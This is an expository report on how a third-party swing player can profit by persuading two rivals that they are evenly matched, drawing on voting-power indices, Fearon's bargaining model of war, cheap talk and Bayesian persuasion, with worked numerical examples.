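# How a third party gains leverage by making two rivals believe they are evenly matched

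## Swing players, close contests and the bargaining model of war

A swing player is a third party whose support can change which of two rivals wins. A small party can be one in a parliament where neither large party has a majority, as can a neutral state that two hostile alliances both want on their side. Its leverage is what it can obtain from the rivals because its choice matters to them. Leverage often has little to do with size and much more to do with closeness, meaning how near the rivals are to parity. When they are almost level, a little help decides the outcome, so the third party can ask a great deal for it, whereas neither rival has much reason to offer much for its support when one is far ahead.

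Rivals seldom know exactly how their strengths compare. They act on the perceived balance, the difference in strength each believes exists, which can differ from the true balance. So a swing player that also informs the rivals has a motive to make the contest look closer than it is. The theory behind this comes from the measurement of voting power and the bargaining model of war.

### A vote of 100 seats

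In a hypothetical chamber of 100 seats, where 51 make a majority, three disciplined blocs hold 49 seats (A), 48 seats (B) and 3 seats (C). No bloc can pass anything alone, but any two can, since even B and C together reach 51. C's 3 seats are therefore worth as much as A's 49 to a partner that needs a majority. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (2008) has the same pattern with weights of 8, 7 and 2 and a quota of 9.

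The usual measure of this comes from *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954). The method takes every possible order of the blocs and adds their seats one bloc at a time. The bloc that first brings the total to a majority is pivotal in that order. A bloc's index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. Three blocs give six orders. The table shows the pivotal bloc in each, with the running total at that point, for the chamber above and for one in which A has 60 seats and B has 37.

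| Order | Seats 49, 48, 3 | Seats 60, 37, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B (97) | A (60) |
| A, C, B | C (52) | A (60) |
| B, A, C | A (97) | A (97) |
| B, C, A | C (51) | A (100) |
| C, A, B | A (52) | A (63) |
| C, B, A | B (51) | A (100) |

In the first chamber each bloc is pivotal twice, so each has an index of one third. In the second, A has all the power and C has none, although C still holds its three seats. C loses its power only because seats move from B to A, and two seats are enough. At 50, 47 and 3, C's index is one sixth. At 51, 46 and 3, it is zero. Filmus, Oren and Soundararajan (2016), in *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights*, note that a minute change in the quota can also make the values swing sharply.

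A small bloc in a hung chamber does not always have leverage. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives the example of four members with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, where the last can never change the winner. The paper also distinguishes indexes of influence, which measure the chance that a vote changes the result, from indexes of the spoils a member can expect. It puts the Shapley–Shubik index in the second group, which is closer to measuring leverage. Its main complaint is that the influence indexes treat every voter as tossing a coin and so ignore how close an election is likely to be. The Shapley–Shubik index also makes an unrealistic assumption, that members are equally likely to join a coalition in any order. A real party with three seats may be unable to join a coalition with one of the others.

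### How uncertainty smooths the drop

The table assumes that everyone knows how many seats each party has. Now suppose C has to sell its support before the election. C is sure of its 3 seats, and A and B will divide the other 97. C can give either rival a majority only if they split those seats 49 to 48, in either order. The figures below show the chance that C will be able to choose the winner under two bell-curve forecasts of A's seats, a loose one with a standard deviation of 5 seats and a tight one with a standard deviation of 1. (About two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the forecast.)

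| Expected lead of A over B | Loose forecast | Tight forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seats | 16% | 68% |
| 4 seats | 15% | 16% |
| 10 seats | 10% | below 0.01% |
| 20 seats | 2% | practically zero |

With the tight forecast, C's bargaining power still falls abruptly as A's lead grows. With the loose one, it falls gradually, and C keeps some even when A leads by ten seats. Before the result is in, C's leverage depends on where the rivals think the balance lies and how sure they are of it. A swing player can try to influence either. If A is known to be ten seats ahead, C gains by spreading doubt about the lead, even without denying it. If the rivals are level, C is better off when everyone is certain of that.

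Statisticians who study elections have reached the same result with real data, for the smallest possible swing player, a single voter. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, use an approximation for the chance that one vote decides a simple two-way election:

exp(−(μ − 0.5)² / 2σ²) / (nσ√(2π))

Here n is the number of voters, μ the share of the vote that the forecast gives one candidate, and σ the standard deviation of that forecast. The chance is highest at μ = 0.5 and falls smoothly on both sides. Using a fuller forecasting model, they put the chance for a voter in an American presidential election at about 1 in 10 million in close years and below 1 in 100 million in landslides such as 1972, though they trust the landslide figures less. They add that better information lowers the chance in most states and raises it in a state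 that is almost evenly divided, which is the pattern in the table. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) found that the chance in 2008 was 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote counted most and 1 in 60 million on average.

Toby Ord's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) uses even less information. If the distribution of possible vote shares has a single peak, the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning give a lower bound on the probability of being decisive. Anyone who wants to seem decisive therefore has reason to talk up the underdog's chance.

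Uncertainty gives small players only limited help. In a 2012 result reported by Filmus and colleagues, Tauman and Jelnov drew all members' weights at random from an exponential distribution and found that a member's expected power was proportional to its weight over a wide range of quotas. Small blocs therefore have little power on average across many possible chambers. C gets its outsized share when people have reason to think that this particular contest is close.

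### Fearon's bargaining model

Unlike a vote with a quota of 51 seats, a war is a gamble, and fighting it is costly. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of how two rivals bargain when they could fight instead. Suppose the prize is worth 1, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1 of the prize. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so B does better to settle as long as A takes less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are cA and cB, this bargaining range runs from p − cA to p + cB.

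The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, here 0.2, and the balance of strength determines only where the range lies. If both sides came to believe that p was 0.5, the range would shift to between 0.4 and 0.6, and A might sign away something it could have kept, without any fighting.

Fearon assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. The costs of war in his model are relative to the stakes, so they are high for a state that cares little about the prize, even if it expects light damage. Under these assumptions, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, so Fearon has to explain why wars happen. One of his two main explanations is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. The other, which matters more here, is that states have private information and a motive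 to misrepresent it.

Private information is what one party knows about strength or resolve and the others do not, such as the quality of its troops, its war plans, how long its people will put up with fighting, or what a third state intends. Sharing it would reveal the range of settlements both sides prefer to war and let them avoid fighting. But if A asked B how hard it would resist and demanded less whenever B sounded tough, every kind of B, brave or timid, would do best to sound tough, and A would learn nothing from the answer. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect; the German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, compares the situation to poker,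 which would be pointless if everyone knew who held which cards.

Mutual optimism means that the two rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. With costs still at 0.1 each, A puts its chance at 0.6 and will not take less than 0.5. If B puts its own chance at 0.55 instead of 0.4, it will not take less than 0.45, so the bargaining range for A's share shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.55. If B's estimate is 0.65, no range is left. The range disappears once the sum of the two estimates exceeds one by at least the combined costs.

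Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved in a decade, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced its strength. Most European observers shared the Russian view. The main exception was Britain, a recent ally of Japan, so an outsider understood the military balance better than Russia did.

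Scholars dispute how much mutual optimism explains. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, and a rational party with secrets should remember that the other side has some too. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) cites the pair's earlier model of mutual optimism, in which war never occurs in equilibrium. The 2011 paper asks what holds for every bargaining procedure in which either side can refuse a deal. It finds that some procedures avoid war altogether if the rivals are unsure only about each other's costs, but that every procedure leaves some chance of war if they are unsure about strength and the costs of war are low. Obscuring the balance of strength thus seems more dangerous than obscuring costs. Gartzke's argument is a reason for caution when reading the history, because if uncertainty is what makes war possible,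 it must also be present in many crises that end peacefully, and one case cannot show that a false estimate caused a war.

### Adding the third party

Fearon's model has two parties, so its results do not carry over without further argument when a swing player is added. He treats a third state as one more thing the rivals may be uncertain about. Fey and Ramsay include an outside country that can make peace possible by subsidising a settlement, but it pays the rivals rather than charging them.

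The simplest way to add a swing player C is to let A's chance of winning depend on what C does. Each rival then compares its chances with C as an ally and as an enemy, and the difference limits what it would offer C. How much C can get depends on how evenly matched the rivals are only if the same help changes the odds more when they are level than when one is far ahead. This is clearly true in the 100-seat chamber, but in a war it is an assumption about how strength turns into victory.

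C can inflate its leverage in three ways. It can exaggerate its weight, as when a party with three seats hints that five members of other parties would follow it. It can exaggerate its readiness to change sides, by opening talks with a bloc that its voters would never let it join. Or it can exaggerate how evenly matched the other two are, by circulating a count that shows them level when A is well ahead. This report covers only the third.

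Claiming that A and B are evenly matched is an odder bluff than the others because the claim is about the listeners. Fearon's argument about sounding tough applies almost unchanged to boasts about one's own weight or freedom, but here each listener knows its own strength better than C does. C therefore has more room to mislead each rival about the other's strength. If A is the stronger, C has to persuade A that B is stronger than it really is, or persuade B that A is weaker than it really is, and the second message is more welcome to its listener.

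Who hears the claim also matters, because a falsehood told privately to the weaker side, B, brings war nearer than a public one that both sides believe. If A and B both accept that the odds are even, their estimates of their own chances of winning still add up to one, and the only harm is that A settles for less. If only B believes it and A still puts its own chance at 0.6, the estimates add up to 1.1 and the bargaining range halves, from 0.2 to 0.1.

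Swing players also differ in what they offer. Some only add strength, such as soldiers or votes. They profit when the rivals overestimate how close the contest is, but they may have no special means of causing that mistake. Others only sell information. They can still tip a contest, since knowing where the enemy is weak helps an army win, and their reports may sell for more while the outcome seems open. A player that does both has the sharpest conflict of interest, because its reports influence how much the rivals will offer for its support. Such a player is an interested supplier, a source of information that gains if the listener believes the contest is close. A rival that knows this has good reason to question how far to trust it.

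## How a misjudged balance changes what rivals will pay

Suppose for now that both rivals believe whatever the swing player tells them about the balance. A small model of a hypothetical contest, with invented numbers, illustrates how much the swing player can earn by falsely telling them they are evenly matched.

### The ceiling price

Rivals A and B contest a prize worth 100 points. A is ahead by d units of strength and wins if its lead plus a random shock, representing luck, is above zero. The shock follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so without outside help A's chance of winning is Φ(d), the share of that distribution below d. The swing player C adds 0.5 to the strength of whichever side it joins, so A's lead becomes d + 0.5 if C joins A and d − 0.5 if C joins B.

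A rival's ceiling price is the most it would pay to have C on its side and not on the other. For A this is

100 × [Φ(d + 0.5) − Φ(d − 0.5)]

and B's is the same, because every point of probability that A gains is one that B loses.

| A's lead (d) | A's chance if C stays out | A's chance with C | A's chance against C | Ceiling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 30.9% | 38.3 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 69.1% | 24.2 |
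| 2 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 6.1 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.6 |

If A's true lead is 2 but both rivals believe it is 0, the price of the same help from C can rise from 6.1 to 38.3, about sixfold. Persuading them that the lead is 1 is enough to quadruple the price. C gains little by lying when the contest really is close, because cutting the perceived lead from 0.5 to 0 only raises the price from 34.1 to 38.3. (These prices are calculated from unrounded chances.)

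Doubt alone helps C, as it did in the 100-seat chamber. If the rivals still expect a lead of 2 but C makes them unsure of it, with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling price rises to 10.6.

At a lead of 2, A pays mostly to keep C from joining B. Having C as an ally rather than a neutral adds only 1.7 points to the value of A's position. The other 4.4 points are what A would lose if C joined B. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) give a general theory of sales in which a buyer who goes without the good suffers a loss that depends on who gets it. They find that a seller can collect money even from buyers who receive nothing, and sometimes does best to take payments and sell to nobody. Their example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but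 feared that they would end up elsewhere. In 1994 Ukraine received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons. The paper also reports an assumption that Russia cancelled around $900 million of debt.

C can also sell its neutrality. At a lead of 2, A would pay up to 4.4 points to keep C from joining B, and B would pay up to 1.7 to keep C from joining A, for a total of 6.1, as much as C could get for an alliance. At parity each would pay up to 19.1, and the total again equals what C could get for an alliance. A third party usually loses something by fighting for one side, so C may well prefer to stay out and charge both. A false report of parity raises C's income by the same factor whether it sells an alliance or its neutrality.

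A swing player that sells information instead of soldiers is in a similar position. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022) models a single seller who offers competing buyers signals about the state of the world. Each buyer gains by acting correctly and loses when a competitor does. If the loss is large enough, the buyers face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does best to act on good information even though they would all be better off if none did.

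### Whom C has to deceive

The price rises only if A underestimates its own strength and B overestimates its own. A single public report that the two are evenly matched produces both errors. C can therefore tell both rivals the same thing, and they cannot expose the deception by comparing what C told them.

Whether C needs to deceive both rivals depends on how it sells its support. Suppose the rivals bid openly and only A believes they are evenly matched. B knows the truth and drops out at 6.1, so A gets C's support for slightly more than that, although it would have bid up to 38.3. If C deceives only B, B wins at the same low price. In open bidding, the price depends on where the loser drops out, so one well-informed rival is enough to keep it low. A may also learn something from seeing B drop out so early.

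Sealed offers suit C better. If A believes the two rivals are evenly matched and assumes that B does too, it will expect B to offer nearly 38.3 and will have to offer about as much itself. A is then wrong about both the balance and B's beliefs, and C collects the full price from A without having to deceive B.

C can also make a final offer. It might demand 35 points from A and threaten to join B if A refuses. If A believes the rivals are evenly matched, it does better to accept, whatever B believes. But A must also believe that C won't lower its demand, which is harder to achieve. If A refuses, C can get at most 6.1 points from an informed B, so it would rather return to A with a lower demand. Jehiel and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that their seller can commit fully to the procedure it announces. A state that needs an ally's money before the fighting starts may be unable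 to make such a commitment.

The threat to join B has another weakness if C cares who wins. *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017) studies a third party that has a favourite but also wants to be on the winning side once it joins one. Suppose that being on the winning side is worth 10 points to C. If A's true lead is 2, C has a 99.4% chance of winning beside A and only a 6.7% chance beside B. C would therefore lose an average of 9.3 points by joining B instead of A, which is more than B would ever pay, so a well-informed A could ignore the threat. If A believed the rivals were evenly matched, A would think C had a 69% chance on either side and would lose nothing by joining B. The false report therefore makes C's threat more believable and raises what A would pay to avert it.

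### Who loses from a shared mistake

Now suppose that war would take 5 points, or 0.05 of the prize, from each side, and that C stays out. If both rivals believe the odds are even, the bargaining range for A's share runs from 45 to 55 points, and they may well settle near half. In fact, A would win about 98% of the time, so fighting is worth 92.7 points to A, and it would accept no less in a settlement if it knew the odds. By settling for half, A gives up more than 40 points. B gets 50 points instead of the 7.3 at most that it could have hoped for if both sides had known the odds. The peace also depends on A's ignorance, because once A learns the true balance, it will prefer war to the deal.

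C's fee makes things worse for A. Suppose the rivals bid C's price up to the ceiling and then, without fighting, divide the prize according to the odds they both believe in. The table shows what each party ends up with when the true lead is 2, whichever rival hires C.

| | Both know the lead is 2 | Both believe in parity |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 93.3 | 30.9 |
| B keeps | 0.6 | 30.9 |
| C receives | 6.1 | 38.3 |

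A loses about 62 points because of the false report, and C and B each gain roughly half of them. So if B discovers the truth, it has good reason to keep quiet, and A cannot count on its rival to expose a supplier that exaggerates B's strength. C's fee does not depend on a war, because its choice of side changes the terms on which the rivals settle, and they will pay for that.

### Separate messages and the risk of war

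Separate messages are more dangerous than a public report. Suppose C tells each rival in confidence that it has a 60% chance of winning. Each then expects 60 − 5 = 55 points from fighting and will accept no less. Together they demand 110 points out of 100, so no deal is possible. C has created mutual optimism, although it has overstated only B's chance. A's true chance is 98%, so A is too optimistic only relative to what C has told B.

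C gives up very little by telling each rival that it is ahead. A rival that believes it has a 60% chance of winning will pay at most 37.2 for C's support, against 38.3 if it believes the sides are evenly matched. The rivals would still go to war after C openly took a side, because their demands would add up to more than 100 points. With C as its ally, A would put its chance at 77% and demand about 72 points. B, which thought it was ahead until C joined A, would still put its own chance at 40% and demand about 35. A swing player that wants to keep the peace can tell each rival that its chance is 55%, which makes the two demands add up to exactly 100, but it has to know the costs of war quite well to choose that figure.

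After two promises of 60%, an outsider would have to add 10 points to the prize to make a settlement possible again. Fey and Ramsay derive the corresponding sum for rivals whose optimism comes from genuine private information. The smallest subsidy that can ensure peace in their analysis equals the combined demands of the strongest possible A and the strongest possible B, minus the prize. When the losses from war are small, this subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize. Repairing the damage from separate messages can therefore require a large subsidy, and the size of C's fee does not indicate how large.

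Deceiving only A has very different effects from deceiving only B. If only A believes in parity, A will settle for 45 points or more. B knows that a war would probably leave it with nothing but the costs, so it will accept almost any terms, and a deal is easy to reach. If only B believes in parity, B insists on 45 points while A insists on 92.7, and they will fight unless one of them changes its mind. C earns only about 6 points from this in open bidding. A swing player that starts with B, the easier one to convince, may therefore cause a war while hardly raising its own price.

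Even truthful information can do harm when only one side has it. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) study two parties who stay in a confrontation until one concedes or a disaster strikes both. They vary how accurately each party knows its own stakes. If the parties start out equal, better knowledge on both sides makes a peaceful end more likely, and a small improvement on one side has half that effect. If they start out unequal, a small improvement on only one side can make disaster more likely. Because the study concerns knowledge of stakes, its results do not carry over directly to reports about strength, but they give reason to doubt that a contest always becomes safer when one party learns something true.

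### When parity adds little to the price

The sixfold increase depends on the contest being fairly decisive, meaning that a small difference in strength strongly changes the chance of winning. In the model, decisiveness falls as luck becomes more important. If the standard deviation of the noise rises from 1 to 4, a lead of 2 gives A only a 69% chance of winning. C's ceiling price is then 9.9 at parity and 8.8 at a lead of 2. The lie that the rivals are evenly matched now raises that ceiling by about 1 point instead of 32, because the outcome is uncertain whether or not they believe it.

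When C's own contribution is small, there is a simple approximation for the factor by which a false report of parity multiplies the price:

exp(d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the true lead and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The factor depends only on the ratio of the lead to the noise. At d = 2, it is about 7.4 with σ = 1 and 1.13 with σ = 4. A lie about the balance therefore gains the third party the most where strength usually decides the outcome, but the rivals must also misjudge their chances by much more in such contests. They must believe the contest is even when the stronger side has a 98% chance of winning with σ = 1, compared with 69% with σ = 4.

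The strength that C, the swing player, adds to a side also limits what the rivals will pay. The table gives C's ceiling price for different amounts of added strength, with the noise set back to 1.

| Strength C adds | Price at a lead of 2 | Price at parity | Gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 38.3 | 32 |
| 1 | 15.7 | 68.3 | 53 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 95.4 | 45 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 99.7 | 16 |

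A swing player that adds 3 can turn A's lead of 2 into a deficit of 1 by joining B, so it can already charge 84.1 points when everyone knows the truth and hardly needs the lie. The lie lets a very small player charge seven times as much, but that is still little. Middling players have the most to gain because they are strong enough to matter in a close contest but too weak to overturn a clear lead.

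Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, also finds that a middling third party is special, but for a different reason. When a third party backs one of the states in a dispute, diplomatic signals can be credible only if the third party is powerful enough but not too powerful. An increase in its power can make war more likely by making credible signalling impossible. A third party so powerful that it doesn't need to lie about the balance can therefore still be dangerous.

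A deeper limit is that the price effect depends on how strength turns into victory. Economists often use a lottery model in which a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, describe it as the workhorse model for lobbying, research races and electoral competition. If A has strength a, B has b and C adds w, the ceiling price in this lottery is

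100 × w / (a + b + w)

which depends on the sum of a and b but not on how A and B divide it. With w = 1, C can charge 4.8 points when the rivals have 10 units each and 4.8 points when they have 15 and 5. A report of false parity earns nothing at all.

A more general version raises each side's strength to a power r before calculating shares, so a higher r makes the contest more decisive. At r = 2, the price in the same example is 9.5 when the rivals are equally strong and 4.9 when their strengths are 15 and 5. At r = 4, the prices are 18.8 and 1.6. The price effect therefore depends on the stronger side winning more than in proportion to its strength, and whether that happens in a given war is an empirical question.

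### Third parties that want something other than a fee

So far C has cared mainly about its payment. In published models, third parties often have other aims, which change what they want their listeners to believe.

*Fomenting Conflict* (Szydlowski, 2023) is the closest paper to the present subject. Its third party sells nothing and profits for as long as two players keep fighting. Each player loses something for every moment he stays in and can quit at any time. Neither knows which of them would win in the end. The third party does know, and it can publish proof but cannot forge it. Other news also keeps arriving and shifts the players' shared opinion of who is stronger.

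When player 1 looks so strong that player 2 is about to give up, the third party starts releasing proof of player 1's strength with a certain probability at each moment, provided he is in fact strong. If the proof appears, the fight ends. Each moment without proof makes player 1 look a little weaker, so player 2 stays in. When player 2 looks too strong, the third party does the same with proof of player 2's strength. This keeps beliefs about the two players in the range where both keep fighting. The third party never makes a false statement, so an audience that only checks whether each message is true would find nothing wrong.

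However, the method can backfire. A player who is close to winning knows that the third party will revive his opponent's hopes, so the fight is worth less to him and he is more willing to quit. On average, the conflict may end sooner than if the third party had stayed silent. The third party does better when it can commit in advance to disclosing later and less precisely. The C of the ceiling-price model faces less of this problem because it collects its fee once and does not have to keep both rivals interested afterwards. Szydlowski also considers a third party that wants one particular player to win. It gains nothing from delay, so it discloses what it knows immediately and the conflict ends. The motive to keep the rivals looking evenly matched therefore comes from profiting from the contest itself, and a loyal ally does not have it.

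In *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, Myatt (2025) studies players who do not know how much the other values the prize. He finds that small differences in perceived strength have large effects. With a deadline, the player believed to be weaker concedes quickly. Greater uncertainty about a player tends to make her stronger. A third party that wants the fight to last may therefore have to keep the two sides' perceived strengths almost equal, and it could help the weaker side by making her harder to judge.

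The organiser of a contest, such as a sports league or a sponsor of research, may want both sides to try hard, and may expect them to do so when the result seems open. Sorokin and Matros show that such an organiser does not always gain by withholding information about the players' own costs of effort. In their model, the organiser gets the most effort by revealing nothing if extra effort by the leader makes the other side's effort less effective, and by revealing everything if it makes the other side's effort more effective. They apply this distinction to politics. Donors and brokers who want favours from the winner may back the candidate who is ahead, which makes the other's spending less useful. Media outlets that profit from a close race have a reason to give the trailing candidate more attention.

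A third party may also care about the issue in dispute. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) models three states bargaining over a policy, represented as a point on a line. The states have full information and no trouble keeping agreements. Fearon showed that two such states always have a deal they both prefer to war, but with three, such a deal may not exist. Suppose the three states want policies at 0, 0.5 and 1, are equally strong and would each lose 0.05 by fighting. By Gallop's formulas, the state at 0 would rather fight the middle state than accept any policy above 0.30, and the state at 1 would rather fight the middle state than accept any policy below 0.70. No policy satisfies both, even though no state is mistaken about anything. This problem does not arise when three states are only dividing a good among themselves.

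In the ceiling-price model, the prize is divisible and C wants only its fee, so only the rivals' beliefs can cause a war. If C also wants a particular outcome, war may break out even when every estimate is accurate. Gallop reports that military disputes with more than two participants turned into wars about 15% of the time, compared with 2% for those with two. This does not show that extra participants cause war, since a dispute already heading for war is also likely to draw in more states.

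C's help can also make war less destructive. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, which studies how the expectation of outside intervention affects arming and negotiation, finds that interventions which reduce the destructiveness of war across the board make conflict more likely. One reason may be that they narrow the bargaining range. If C's help cut each side's loss from fighting from 5 points to 2, the range would shrink from 10 points to 4. Two rivals who each put their chance of winning at 53% could have settled before, but now no deal would satisfy both. A smaller exaggeration by C would then be enough to start a war.

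A third party that wants peace can use the same kind of information for the opposite purpose. *Conflict prevention by Bayesian persuasion* (Hennigs, 2021) describes a mediator that investigates how strong each side is and commits, before knowing what it will find, to passing its findings to the opponent. This can persuade the two sides not to fight, which lowers the probability of war. An interested supplier would have much the same knowledge but would not have made that commitment.

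## When a rival should believe a supplier that profits from closeness

If supplier C has not committed itself to a way of reporting, and rival A knows that C earns more when the contest looks close, A can disregard whatever C says about the balance. A's own estimate then still sets C's ceiling price. How much C can still gain depends on what backs its claims and how well A understands its motive.

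### Statements that cost nothing

Cheap talk is any statement that the speaker can make at no expense and the listener cannot check. Suppose a contest is either close or lopsided, and A thinks it is close with probability 0.3. A will buy C's help only if that probability reaches 0.6. C knows the truth, but a sale is worth the same to it either way, so if A believed C, C would say "close" every time. A can work this out, so it learns nothing from hearing "close", keeps its estimate at 0.3, and does not buy. Even in the 30 contests out of 100 that are close, C loses the sale and A goes without help it would have wanted.

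Two sides whose aims differ only a little can still communicate to some extent. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. In equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and under some further assumptions the reports are more informative when the two sides' aims are closer.

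For example, A's lead might be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 points, and an adviser might want A to think it is 4 points smaller than it is, so that A stays careful. If the adviser gave exact figures, it would subtract 4 points, A would add them back, and the adviser would subtract more. But the adviser can credibly say whether the lead is below or above 28, which A takes to mean a lead of about 14 or 34. If the lead is exactly 28, the adviser wants A to believe 24, which is equally far from both. It prefers the lower message when the lead is smaller and the higher one when the lead is larger, so it has no reason to lie. If the adviser wants to subtract 10 points or more, no such division works and A learns nothing.

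C, a swing player that profits from closeness, is less believable than this adviser because C wants A to believe the rivals are evenly matched whatever the truth is. The adviser at least wants A to believe in a larger lead when the lead is larger. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) lists senders whose preferences do not depend on the truth as a special case. If two of C's messages led to different prices, C would always send the one that paid more, so A could learn nothing from C's message.

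C may still be believable about which rival is ahead. The ceiling price depends on the size of the lead, not on who holds it, so C has no reason to lie about this if it cares only about its fee. A could also ask for C's estimate after A and C have agreed on the fee, when C gains nothing by exaggerating unless it hopes to sell again.

### Why neutrality does not make C honest

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) argues that a mediator's warning that the other side will fight is more believable when the mediator favours the party being warned. By this argument, A has less reason to believe such a warning from C, which has no favourite, than from A's own ally. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me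 this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević accepted NATO's terms. A Russian source said that Milošević had been told by the Russians to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Kydd's explanation for the different responses is that Haig sympathised with Britain, while Russia's preferences were aligned with Serbia's. He acknowledges that another scholar disputes this account of 1999.

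In Kydd's model, country 1 is content with what it holds but does not know whether country 2 would fight for more. In his example, country 1 holds 0.6 of the prize, would win a war with probability 0.4 and would lose 0.3 by fighting. There is a 50% chance that country 2 is willing to fight, and the mediator has a hint about this that is right 60% of the time. Suppose the hint is that country 2 will not fight. If the mediator passes this on, country 1 tries to keep 0.5, and the mediator puts the risk of war at 20%. If the mediator instead says that country 2 will fight, country 1 tries to keep only 0.42, and the mediator puts the risk at 3%. A mediator who wants only peace will therefore lie, and because country 1 expects this, it ignores the warning even when it is true.

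Country 1 can believe a mediator who would be sorry to see it concede too much. If war costs the mediator as much as it costs country 1, Kydd's formulas require the mediator to value country 1's share between 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as country 1 does. Above that range, the mediator would hide country 2's readiness to fight to prevent a concession.

The statistical support for the theory is indirect. Kydd cites Gelpi's finding that, in crises between 1918 and 1988, a challenger did worse when the mediator was its own ally. This fits the theory, but many of those mediators were great powers that may have used rewards and threats as well. The value of bias also depends on the mediator's task. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006), the task is to make two parties trust each other, and a mediator biased towards one of them is ineffective, as is one who cares only about cooperation.

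Kydd studies mediators who provide information about resolve, not strength, and he excludes those who gain from prolonging a conflict, so his results do not apply directly to swing players. But the reasoning is even less favourable to C. Suppose C says that A's lead is 0 when it is 2, and A gives C 38.3 points instead of 6.1. C gains 32.2 points at A's expense. C would refrain from this lie only if it valued A's points at least as much as its own, but then it would help A for nothing and could hardly threaten to join B. So if C were attached enough to A to be believed, it would lose most of its leverage over A.

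Even an honest C could mislead A if its information came from B. Kydd points out that a party with a reason to bluff its opponent has the same reason to bluff the mediator. B gains when A believes they are evenly matched, so C would need evidence that B cannot easily fake. Third parties with access to such evidence may not be impartial. Haig's long association with British officials allowed him to judge British intentions, but it probably also made him favour their side.

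### A reporting rule the buyer can see

C can do better if it gives up some of its freedom to lie by adopting a committed reporting rule, which is a known and binding rule for what a supplier will report in each situation. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate the value of such a rule with a prosecutor and a judge. 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the full result. He can choose an investigation that leads to convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows what he is doing.

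The same method works for C. Suppose C commits to reporting "close" in every close contest and in 2/7 of the lopsided ones, and A knows this rule. Of 100 contests, 30 are close and 70 are lopsided, so C reports "close" 30 + 20 = 50 times. When A hears "close", it calculates that the contest is close with probability 30/50 = 0.6, just enough to make it buy. C therefore sells in 50% of contests, compared with 30% if it always told the truth. In general, the highest share of contests in which C can sell is A's initial probability that a contest is close divided by the probability at which A buys, here 0.3/0.6.

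C may also be able to prove its claims. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. If C can prove that a contest is close whenever that is true, A will take a lack of proof as a sign that the contest is lopsided, so C sells only in close contests. The table compares these arrangements with the case in which A simply trusts C.

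| What backs C's word | How often C says "close" | A's belief on hearing it | How often A buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and A knows C's motive | 100% | 0.3 | 0% |
| Proof that C can withhold but not forge | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| A committed reporting rule | 50% | 0.6 | 50% |
| Nothing, but A trusts C completely | 100% | 1 | 100% |

C could commit itself through its choice of investigation. It might agree in advance to publish a count of B's guns and invite A's officers to watch, but not check whether the guns have shells. The count is always high if B is strong, but it is also high if B is weak and has kept guns it cannot fire. A sees an honest count and knows its limits, but any error suits C because it makes a weak B look strong.

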